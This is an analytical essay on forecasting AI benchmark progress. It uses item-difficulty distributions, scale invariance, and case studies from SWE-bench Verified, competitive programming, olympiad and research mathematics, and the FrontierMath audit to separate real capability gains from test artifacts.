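| Bell curve | 50% at 0, 75% at 0.67 | 1.08, 1.32 | 1.35, 2.82 | 1.28, 2.33 |
| Heavy tail | 50% at 0, 75% at 0.67 | 1.08, 1.32 | 1.35, 2.82 | 1.56, 5.75 |
| Two clusters | 40% at 0, 67% at 0.5 | 0.92, 1.08 | 1.15, 2.22 | 5.00, 5.82 |
| Narrow and hard | 2% at 2.5, 16% at 2.75 | 4.11, 4.28 | 3.21, 3.50 | 3.32, 3.58 |

Extending a straight line means assuming that the density of items stays constant up to 100%. The resulting forecast is too early on the first three tests and too late on the narrow one, where the density is about to rise. Fitting a logistic curve means assuming that difficulty follows a logistic distribution and that ability grows steadily. The logistic distribution has slightly heavier tails than a bell curve, so the logistic forecast of when the score reaches 99% is a little late on the bell-curve test. On the heavy-tailed test, it is almost three years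 early.

A forecaster can be wrong twice about the two-cluster test. Extrapolating the early scores gives 99% within about two years, but reaching it actually takes almost six. If the forecaster refits at year three, using only the scores from years two and three, both methods predict that the score will stay at 80% forever, about a year before it starts to climb again. Forecasts for the narrow test are just as bad while the score is zero, because a run of zeros is consistent with the score rising at any later date.

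Short forecasts are much safer because the density barely changes over the small range of difficulty they cover. On the bell-curve test at 75%, a line with the current slope predicts a gain of 2.6 points over 30 days, and the true gain is 2.5. Over several years, the model moves through a range of difficulty where nobody has measured the density. Even short projections are uncertain, so *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which fits a straight line to a benchmark's scores and projects it 30 days ahead, gives that projection a weight of only 20% in its measure of how much room the benchmark has left.

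### A heavy tail or slower progress?

Suppose a score reaches 75% after 0.67 years, 90% after 1.56 and 99% after 5.75. Either steady progress on the heavy-tailed test or slowing progress on a bell-curve test would produce these dates. In the bell-curve case, ability grows by one unit a year at first, by about 0.7 units a year on average between 75% and 90%, and by about 0.25 units a year between 90% and 99%. The score's rate of change, dS/dt, is the product of density and speed, so halving either one has the same effect. Both explanations therefore give the same score on every date, and no amount of score data can distinguish them.

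The problem goes deeper than missing data. Any increasing function g can restretch the scale. If it moves every difficulty b to g(b) and every ability θ to g(θ), each model still solves the same items, on the same dates. One particular choice is

g(b) = Φ⁻¹(F(b))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This function gives each item the position it would have in a bell curve, according to its rank in difficulty. Any smooth distribution of difficulty, however heavy its tail, turns into a perfect bell curve. The very hard items move inward, and the model's growth on the new scale slows down to match.

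So saying that a benchmark has a heavy tail is meaningful only if we specify how ability grows on the difficulty scale. For example, if one unit of difficulty is the ability that the best models gain in a year, the claim that very hard items are common could be true or false. Without such a specification, whether the tail is heavy depends only on the scale we choose.

IRT's formulas limit how the ability scale can be stretched, but less than they seem to. They require the chance of success to rise along a logistic curve, and uneven stretching would change the curve's shape. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in six sets of test data, and that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removed the correlation. The pattern had seemed to be a property of the items, but it depended on the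 choice of scale. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) reports that IRT can give scales with meaningful intervals under the right conditions, but that psychometricians disagree about this and have published many contradictory statements. The dispute hardly matters for the hardest items, because an item with no successes has no visible curve to constrain the scale.

Economists have found the same problem in education. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, examined two US surveys in which the gap between white and Black children's reading scores appeared to grow during the first years of school. Plausible alternative scales that kept all the scores in the same order reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. In their made-up example with two groups of 20 children and four possible scores, the gap can be anything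 from 0 to 1.20 standard deviations, depending on how much each step between scores is worth.

Bond and Lang list three responses. The most cautious is to accept only conclusions that hold on every scale. For AI benchmarks, that leaves the order of the models and the dates when they solved particular items. The second is to assume that ability has a known distribution, such as a bell curve. A forecaster who makes the equivalent assumption about difficulty rules out a heavy tail without testing for one. The third is to tie scores to something outside the test, as economists have done with later earnings. Only this response lets a forecaster test for a heavy tail.

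### Do scores have natural units?

Lizka (2026) brought the AI version of this argument to a wider audience in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lizka argues that most benchmarks are a "grab-bag" of tasks, and that choosing and weighting the tasks stretches some parts of the capability scale and compresses others. A ten-point gain early on may therefore represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later. Scores can still rank models loosely and record milestones, but Lizka considers them very unreliable for claims that progress is slowing, that AI is more than halfway to some goal, or that models are on track to score 80% by the end of the year.

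Lizka's main example is FrontierMath. If a new model solves 60 more problems than the last one, a new training method may have made it much better at mathematics. Or the 60 problems may all have required one skill that the earlier model lacked. To find out, you have to look at which problems the model solved, and then you are using the benchmark more as a collection of test cases than as a measurement.

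The argument is right about amounts of progress but seems too strong about dates. "Models will reach 80% by December" is a statement about an observable score, so it can be true or false whatever the units of capability are. The forecast needs scores to change in a regular way, and the table above shows when a straight line or a logistic curve fits them. If the difficulty of a test's questions follows a bell curve, a forecaster can get the date for 90% nearly right without any view about what one unit of ability means.

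A reader replying to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asks when the rule of thumb that "straight lines remain straight" predicts well. The reader thinks it can work even on a warped axis, provided the warp is simple and has made the trend straight so far, and asks for a counterexample. The heavy-tailed test is close to one. If a forecaster transforms its scores with the inverse of the bell curve, the trend is almost straight from 25% to 75% and then bends. Until then, the transformation had been checked only on items that models could solve.

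Other replies suggest better units. One proposes treating each benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models and using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. The difference between two ratings then gives the odds that one model beats the other. But the method discards the size of each win, as its proposer admits, and the odds between two models give no information about an item that both fail. Another reply suggests recording the percentage of people a model outperforms. Bond and Lang had already answered a similar suggestion by pointing out that percentiles are one more rescaling, which gives every step in rank the same value.

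Lizka is less worried about measures that estimate a real quantity, such as the length of software task that a model can usually complete, or how much faster people work with AI help. These measures have natural units, such as hours, but a forecaster describing the tail must still choose between hours and their logarithm. Tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, but on the plain scale the last one is far from the rest. The choice depends on which scale models advance along at a steady speed.

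### Fixing the speed from outside

Computing power could serve as an outside clock. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was about the same. If that relationship holds at the frontier, steady exponential growth in compute should bring steady growth in the logarithm of the time horizon. If a benchmark's scores then slowed while compute kept growing at the same rate, the slowdown would reflect the benchmark's own tail of hard questions. If growth in compute had slowed too, that would be the more natural explanation. Better algorithms also multiply effective compute by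 an estimated 3.5 times a year, and a change in that rate could be mistaken for the effect of a tail.

Difficulty labels can also come from outside the test. *CurveShift* (2026) uses three sets of results in which people rated the difficulty of each item independently of the models. It separates a level shift, in which a model's ability rises by the same amount on all items, from a change of shape, in which results on hard items move differently from the rest. It found that the shape changed gradually over the period studied, so a single speed for the whole test is only an approximation. The method has to assume values for discrimination, so the paper reports the effect for a range of them.

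A third check comes from *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), which measured an acceleration in how children learn words and tested whether the spread of difficulty among the words had created it. The researchers refitted their model to the middle half of the words, the middle quarter, and the easy and hard halves separately. The acceleration stayed about the same, which suggests that the children's learning was itself accelerating. An AI forecaster could similarly remove a benchmark's hardest items and see whether an apparent slowdown remains. The limitation is that every word in the study had been learned by at least some of the children, whereas the items that matter most to the forecaster may not have been solved by any model.

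### Testing for a tail with task lengths

SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark for trying an outside measure of difficulty, because engineers estimated how long each of its 500 problems would take a person. The problems are real ones from open-source Python projects, mostly bug fixes. Forecasters have proposed using the time estimates to test for a tail of very long problems. If the times are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve. If models also advance steadily along the logarithmic scale, the score should follow the cumulative bell curve over time. Falling behind that curve late on would suggest a fatter right tail or slower progress.

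Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are roughly lognormal. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the tasks take under 15 minutes, 52% take between 15 minutes and an hour, 8% take between one and four hours, and three tasks take more than four hours. A lognormal distribution that matches the first two bands has a median of about 19 minutes and would put fewer than one task in 500 above four hours. The actual number is higher, but three tasks are too few to count much against the fit.

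Suppose the longest task that models can handle doubles in length every seven months, and that a model solves every task shorter than its limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. At the assumed rate, it would have reached about 91%. A forecaster running the test that month would have found a clear lag and concluded that the benchmark had a fat tail or that progress had slowed.

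About six months later, the lag had disappeared. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that gives every model the same minimal tools, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% in a version labelled November 2025, and Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on September 1, 2026. At the assumed speed, scores would rise from 76.4% to between 96% and 97% over that period, almost exactly matching the actual rise.

The agreement depends on the assumed speed, so it is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster who expected a doubling every three months would have predicted a score above 99.9% by September and would still see a fat tail. OpenAI also found faulty tests among the problems that models often failed, which could explain part of the lag. It found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and memorising them could explain part of the recovery.

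The results for each length of task raise a further difficulty:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 74% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 43% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Pro did worse on longer tasks, but there was no sharp cutoff. It failed about one in eight of the shortest tasks and solved more than two in five of those that take one to four hours. Because the benchmark has few long tasks, more than three quarters of the model's failures were on tasks that engineers had estimated would take people no more than an hour. These shorter tasks therefore accounted for most of the gap between 76% and 97%.

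## What happened on the hardest tiers of mathematics and programming?

SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks in its longest band, too few to show how models progress on very hard items. Contest programming and mathematics have many more such items, and people usually judged their difficulty before any model attempted them. A forecaster can therefore see how long models scored near zero on hard problems, how quickly that changed, and whether models solved them in the order people would expect.

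### Programming problems with human ratings

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates contestants by their results against each other and puts problems on the same scale. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it. The Elo formula gives the chance for any other gap:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

R is the contestant's rating and D is the problem's. This is the Rasch model in different units, with about 174 rating points to one unit of ability. A contestant has a 91% chance of solving a problem rated 400 points below them and a 9% chance of solving one rated 400 points above.

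*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratings to sort 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. Problems rated up to 2000 are easy, and a world-class contestant typically solves one in about 15 minutes. Problems above 2000 and up to 3000 are medium, and anything higher is hard. More than 99.9% of participants fail the hard problems. The ratings are based on people's results, so problems were not placed in the hard tier because models found them hard.

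In June 2025 the best model in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, with one attempt at each and no tools. The other 19 models also solved none of the hard problems.

A drop from 53% to zero looks like a cliff, but a score near zero is about what the Elo formula predicts. Zheng and colleagues estimated o4-mini-high's rating at 2116. The table gives the chance of success for a solver at that rating and at two higher ones:

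| Problem rating | Solver at 2116 | Solver at 2719 | Solver at 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 66% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 2500 | 10% | 78% | 95% |
| 3000 | 0.6% | 17% | 50% |
| 3500 | 0.03% | 1% | 5% |

The model did better on the medium tier than its rating of 2116 implies. If medium problems are spread evenly from 2000 to 3000, a solver with that rating should get about 19% of them, and it would take a rating of about 2540 to get the model's 53%. But even a solver at 2540 would have only a 7% chance on a problem rated 3000, and less on harder ones, so the model's zero on the hard tier can be explained without any special barrier at 3000.

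The rating also shows how far the model was from solving hard problems, which a score of zero can't show. At 2116, it was 884 points short of an even chance of solving the easiest problems in the hard tier. OpenAI's o3-mini, released two and a half months earlier, was rated 1777. At that pace the gap would close in six or seven months, though two models are far too few to establish a trend.

Tools and repeated attempts can raise a model's rating by hundreds of points. OpenAI reported the 2719 rating in the table for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues found that ten attempts raised o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, and they conjecture that tools explain most of the remaining 400 points or so, partly because a terminal lets a model run its program before submitting it. They compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people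 of similar rating, and 45 more of the model's programs failed on the sample inputs printed with the problem. Still, no version of o4-mini solved a hard problem with repeated attempts.

Two problems with the same human rating could also differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on their type. People perform at a fairly similar level across types of problem, but o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level (2400) on combinatorics and at around 1500 on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge. By the Elo formula, a solver at 2400 has a 36% chance of solving a problem rated 2500, while a solver at 1500 has a 0.3% chance.

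In September 2025, about three months after the study, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. The best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). According to OpenAI, the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. Many of the 12 problems would probably rate below 3000, so this isn't a score on the hard tier. But every human team missed at least one problem that the system solved, which would have been surprising for a solver rated near 2116.

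*LiveOIBench* (2025) reported a weaker result that autumn. On its 403 problems from informatics olympiads, GPT-5 placed at about the 82nd percentile of human contestants on average. The IOI gives gold medals to roughly the top twelfth of participants, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), so GPT-5's average was below that standard. This is compatible with the ICPC result, because the ICPC system included an unreleased model and could resubmit after a failure.

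Developers do not always publish later results on the hard tier, which makes progress there difficult to track. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a March 2026 paper on an open model, reports LiveCodeBench Pro scores for the easy and medium tiers only. Anyone relying on such papers would not notice when models began to solve hard problems.

### From school contests to the olympiad

Competition mathematics also has tiers of difficulty. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems over two days, each requiring a written proof worth up to seven points. Problems usually get harder within each day, so the third and sixth tend to be the hardest.

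The experimental models from Google and OpenAI that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earned full marks on the first five problems, for 35 of 42 points. They missed Problem 6, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. Evan Chen rated that problem far harder than the other five.

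By January 2026, basically every frontier model could score gold on the most recent mathematical olympiad, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, who gave this as a baseline when asked in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* about the hardest mathematics AI could do. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's paper, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

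The models therefore took one year to get from missing one problem in 2025 to a perfect score in 2026. This is thin evidence of progress on the hardest tier, because it rests on a single problem and the two exams were different. The hardest problem in 2026 may have suited the models better. The olympiad also can't measure further progress, since it has no harder problems left for them to solve.

### Ten unpublished proofs

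*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research instead of contest problems. The contributors had already solved each problem, in a proof of at most eight pages, but had not published the proof, so no model could have memorised it. Thirty experts refereed the AI systems' proofs without knowing which system had written them.

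In late April 2026, the contributors tried their ten problems on versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of them. About five weeks later, the organisers gave up to 24 hours to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three university-built programs that call public models many times. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of these four systems produced a proof that the referees accepted as it stood or with minor revisions.

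The score on the same ten problems rose from zero to seven without a new generation of models. Most of the change seems to come from a stronger version of GPT-5.5 and much more computing time. Pooling four systems mattered less, since the best one got six or seven problems basically right by itself, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The initial zero is also partly due to how the problems were chosen. The organisers wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and they used the quick trials to check this. A set chosen this way will start near zero even if its problems are only just beyond the models' limit.

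Spending more helped on some problems but not on others. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 to run on all ten problems, while the program from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799. On Problem 3, about weighted sums of random variables, the referees accepted a proof that cost $712 and rejected ones that cost $16 and $637. On Problem 4, in metric geometry, the four systems cost about $1,250 in total and made no substantial progress.

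The time people had spent on the problems was a poor guide to these results. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at roughly a third of his working time. Problem 5, about a differential equation with random noise, had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture that Richard Schwartz had worked on intermittently for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof, often without citing it.

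Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled results already in the literature. Ten problems are too few to establish this pattern, but it suggests that forecasters should consider how close a problem is to the nearest published argument, as well as how long people took to solve it. Nature concluded in June that the models had not matched top mathematicians' problem-solving skills, though that judgement concerned problems that somebody had already solved.

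### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are at the hardest end of the scale, since by definition everyone who has tried them has failed. In January 2026 Epoch AI launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection whose solutions a computer program can check. According to Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems*, the first problem an AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried it several times themselves. Brian, who contributed the problem, had placed it in the "moderately interesting" category. A commenter at Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved three of 50 problems by August, mostly towards the less interesting end.

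This tier therefore stayed near zero for at least half a year, and models started with its easiest problems. The collection also changed during that time. In March Epoch AI removed a problem that an AI had already solved, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. The decision was reasonable, but removing a solved problem lowers the score and makes the remaining set harder. The rules for credit changed too. In August Epoch counted a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, because the solvers could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" and suggested counting such cases as AI solutions when an analysis has to label each solution as either human or AI.

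A larger collection comes from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of questions of very uneven difficulty. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026) described answers to those questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, had hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", in effect a heavy tail. Quanta reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old and had been overlooked.

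As Bloom expected, many of the early AI solutions used small modifications of known techniques to settle questions that mathematicians had forgotten. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an earlier run in which a search agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. But by the summer of 2026, AI had also solved a few Erdős problems that were famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture.

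Adamczewski and Bloom then tried to identify the hardest problems in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the site's 652 open problems, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four solved none.

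By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That was a quarter of the intended core in less than three months. The list counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release earlier in October.

The 3% and 25% results on the same set differ for several reasons. The benchmark allows only one attempt and penalises a model that finds an argument but can't formalise it. OpenAI also used a better, unreleased model, which probably mattered more than money. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, and the benchmark's $300 limit falls within that range.

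Some of the remaining conjectures may be solved together. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new insight could conceivably settle all seven, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising. The seven would then effectively be a single item in the tail.

Experts also misjudged how far apart some problems were. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeros of a certain function lie, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release was the first to rule out zeros in more than a thin sliver of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. The full hypothesis followed only about six weeks later, on November 20,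 when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it working with internal Claude models.

### Successes with and without a denominator

A list of famous theorems is a poor guide to how fast the tail is shrinking, because companies choose which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. The commenter at Understanding AI relays that OpenAI had also tried the Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, without success, and guesses that the overall success rate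 was at most 1–5%.

In its October release, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, or 9%. Almost all came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so human guidance explains little of the total. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions, the model solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so the figure can vary widely with the choice of problems and the definition of success.

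Ranking problems by how often papers mention them also avoids selecting only the ones AI solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems this way. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a single year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

| Set of problems | Number | Solved | Share | Conditions |
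|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Erdős statements, search agent | 353 | 9 | 3% | one system, whatever had a formal statement |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% | one attempt, $300 limit, proof in Lean |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | 3 | 6% | AI solutions by August 2026 |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% | unreleased model, includes partial results |
| FrontierMath Erdős, anyone | 68 | 17 | 25% | any method, by October 29, 2026 |
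| djbinder's most-discussed problems | 100 | 32 | 32% | any method, six months |

The highest share is for the most famous problems, though one might expect them to be the hardest. This is partly because the rows cover different dates and conditions, and the last two count successes by anybody, with no limit on attempts. Famous problems also attract more attempts. But the pattern also appears within OpenAI's release, whose 372 results include 90 of the 500 problems that an AI ranked as most important, or 18% of them. If the model tried all 500, its success rate on them was about twice its rate on the rest. Prominence evidently reflects how much mathematicians care about a problem, and is little help in predicting how hard the problem is for a model.

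The AI results don't seem unusually concentrated in problems where a single counterexample settles a general claim and a computer can search for one. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The 51 Erdős conjectures still open at the end of October include many that strong models had already failed to solve, so they are probably harder for models, on average, than the 17 that were solved. A forecaster who assumes that another quarter will be solved every three months ignores this difference in difficulty. But the same reasoning applied in August, when all 68 were still unsolved after decades of human effort and attempts by earlier models, and a forecaster relying on it would not have anticipated the 17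 solutions that followed.

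## Are the last unsolved questions hard, or are they broken?

Most benchmark items have an answer key or a program that checks the answer, and either can be wrong. A model may then give the right answer and lose the point, which makes the item look too hard for it. A wrong key can't explain why models fail to settle an open conjecture, because an open conjecture has no key. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath in 2026, and some models have scores on both versions, which show how large the effect of such errors can be.

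### FrontierMath before the repairs

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 as examples, and scored models on the remaining 290 and 48.

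When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. OpenAI soon announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. David Matolcsi recounts in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2025, Matolcsi tried the related o3-mini on Hungarian school competitions, and it did somewhat worse than Matolcsi had in ninth grade.

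Matolcsi suspected that the answer format explained the mismatch. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check, such as an integer or a matrix, and Matolcsi had found from selecting contest problems that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write in that format. Many FrontierMath problems might therefore be unexpectedly easy for a model that calculates well. A slightly better model could double the score if plenty of these easy problems were still unsolved, but if o3-mini had already solved them, doubling the score would take a model much better at mathematics.

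Even the starting point was uncertain, because OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch AI's own test of the model gave 11%. According to a reply from Epoch AI's side to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the model's reasoning in the high-scoring run was extremely long, and it used the extra length to catch many of its own errors.

A later result fits Matolcsi's suspicion. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

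### What repeated attempts can show

Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 in October 2025 were an attempt to find out how many of the failed problems were within reach. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, then

pass@N = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all problems

A problem that the model solves one time in ten counts on average as 0.1 of a solved problem in pass@1, which allows one attempt, and as 0.97 in pass@32, which allows 32. A problem it can never solve adds nothing to either score. The gap between the two scores therefore comes from problems that the model can solve, but not reliably. This assumes that lucky guesses are rare, as they are on FrontierMath, where most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

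| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling. Epoch AI extended the pattern, which gave a gain of half a point for the next doubling and none after that. It guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, but acknowledged that a function growing very slowly without limit would also fit the data.

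Epoch AI then made a rougher estimate of how much of FrontierMath all models together could solve with more runs, starting from the 57% of problems that at least one recorded run had solved. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points, and more runs of the other models another six, for a cap of about 70%. Of the remaining 30%, Epoch AI allowed 10 points for faulty problems, a little more than the 7% it had estimated when it released the benchmark. The other 20% of problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

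Different models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were each solved in at least two groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs added only one problem that no other run had solved. The models may share a limit in ability, but faulty problems would produce the same pattern, since no model can reliably get credit for them.

Pass@N can also miss problems that are only slightly beyond a model. Epoch AI tried ten unsolved problems another 100 times each, and all thousand attempts failed. If every problem had been like Epoch AI's ten-step example, where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, this would still have happened 38% of the time. So the test ruled out a large supply of moderately difficult problems, but the ten could have been broken, far too hard, or nearly within reach.

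Tier 4 shows how quickly models can come to solve more of a benchmark's problems. In autumn 2025, models had solved only nine of its 48 problems (19%) on any run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By the time of GPT-5.4 the next year, they had solved 20 (42%).

### The audit

There had been early signs that some problems were faulty. systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong reference answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. If no problem had both a wrong answer and missing assumptions, those two faults affected 23% of the sample. Matolcsi also found in five minutes that the first public example made no sense as written. Apparently nobody had told Epoch AI in the four months since it published the problem. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong, but had heard that models reached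 approximately correct answers anyway, so a faulty problem isn't always impossible to solve.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers from five models on one Tier 4 problem. A second Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI fixed the error and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved the corrected problem. A public example was also misstated, and several models had correctly answered the question as written.

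In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI then had people check the problems and released version 2 on June 12. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. Together these are 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

Epoch AI's 10% allowance for errors was therefore far too small. In October 2025, 125 of the 290 scored problems in Tiers 1–3 had never been solved, and the audit later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. The totals don't show how many problems belong to both groups, and models had probably solved some faulty problems by working out what the writer meant. Still, faults could explain why most of the 125 had gone unsolved.

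Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Three months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had set the record on version 1 with 50% and 38%.

### How much was the correction, and how much the models?

Comparing the same model on both versions separates the two effects. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Pro's scores on Tiers 1–3. For Tier 4, gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5's version 1 score, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives its version 2 score.

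The table also includes a predicted version 2 score for each model, which is its version 1 score divided by the share of version 1 problems that were sound (57% in Tiers 1–3 and 62% in Tier 4). This prediction assumes that the model failed every faulty problem on version 1 and that the repaired problems are as hard as the rest.

| Model and tiers | Version 1 | Predicted for version 2 | Version 2 |
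|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 91% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 57% | about 75% |

The faults in the Tiers 1–3 problems are enough to explain GPT-5.5 Pro's entire 35-point gain, which brought its score to 87% on the corrected version. Claude Fable 5 also scored 87% on that version, so its apparent lead over GPT-5.5 Pro's old score came from the corrections to the test.

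On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 gained 40 points, more than predicted. It solved about 31 problems, up from 17, but the audit repaired only 12, so at least two of the new successes were on problems that had not changed. Chance variation between runs or different test settings could explain those. Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same version, so of the 53 points between GPT-5.5's old score and Claude Fable 5's new one, about 40 came with the change of version and 13 from a better model.

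Better models matter more over a longer period. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. If that score was on version 1, it solved at most four problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 repaired problems, it would have reached only 39% on version 2, less than half of Claude Fable 5's score.

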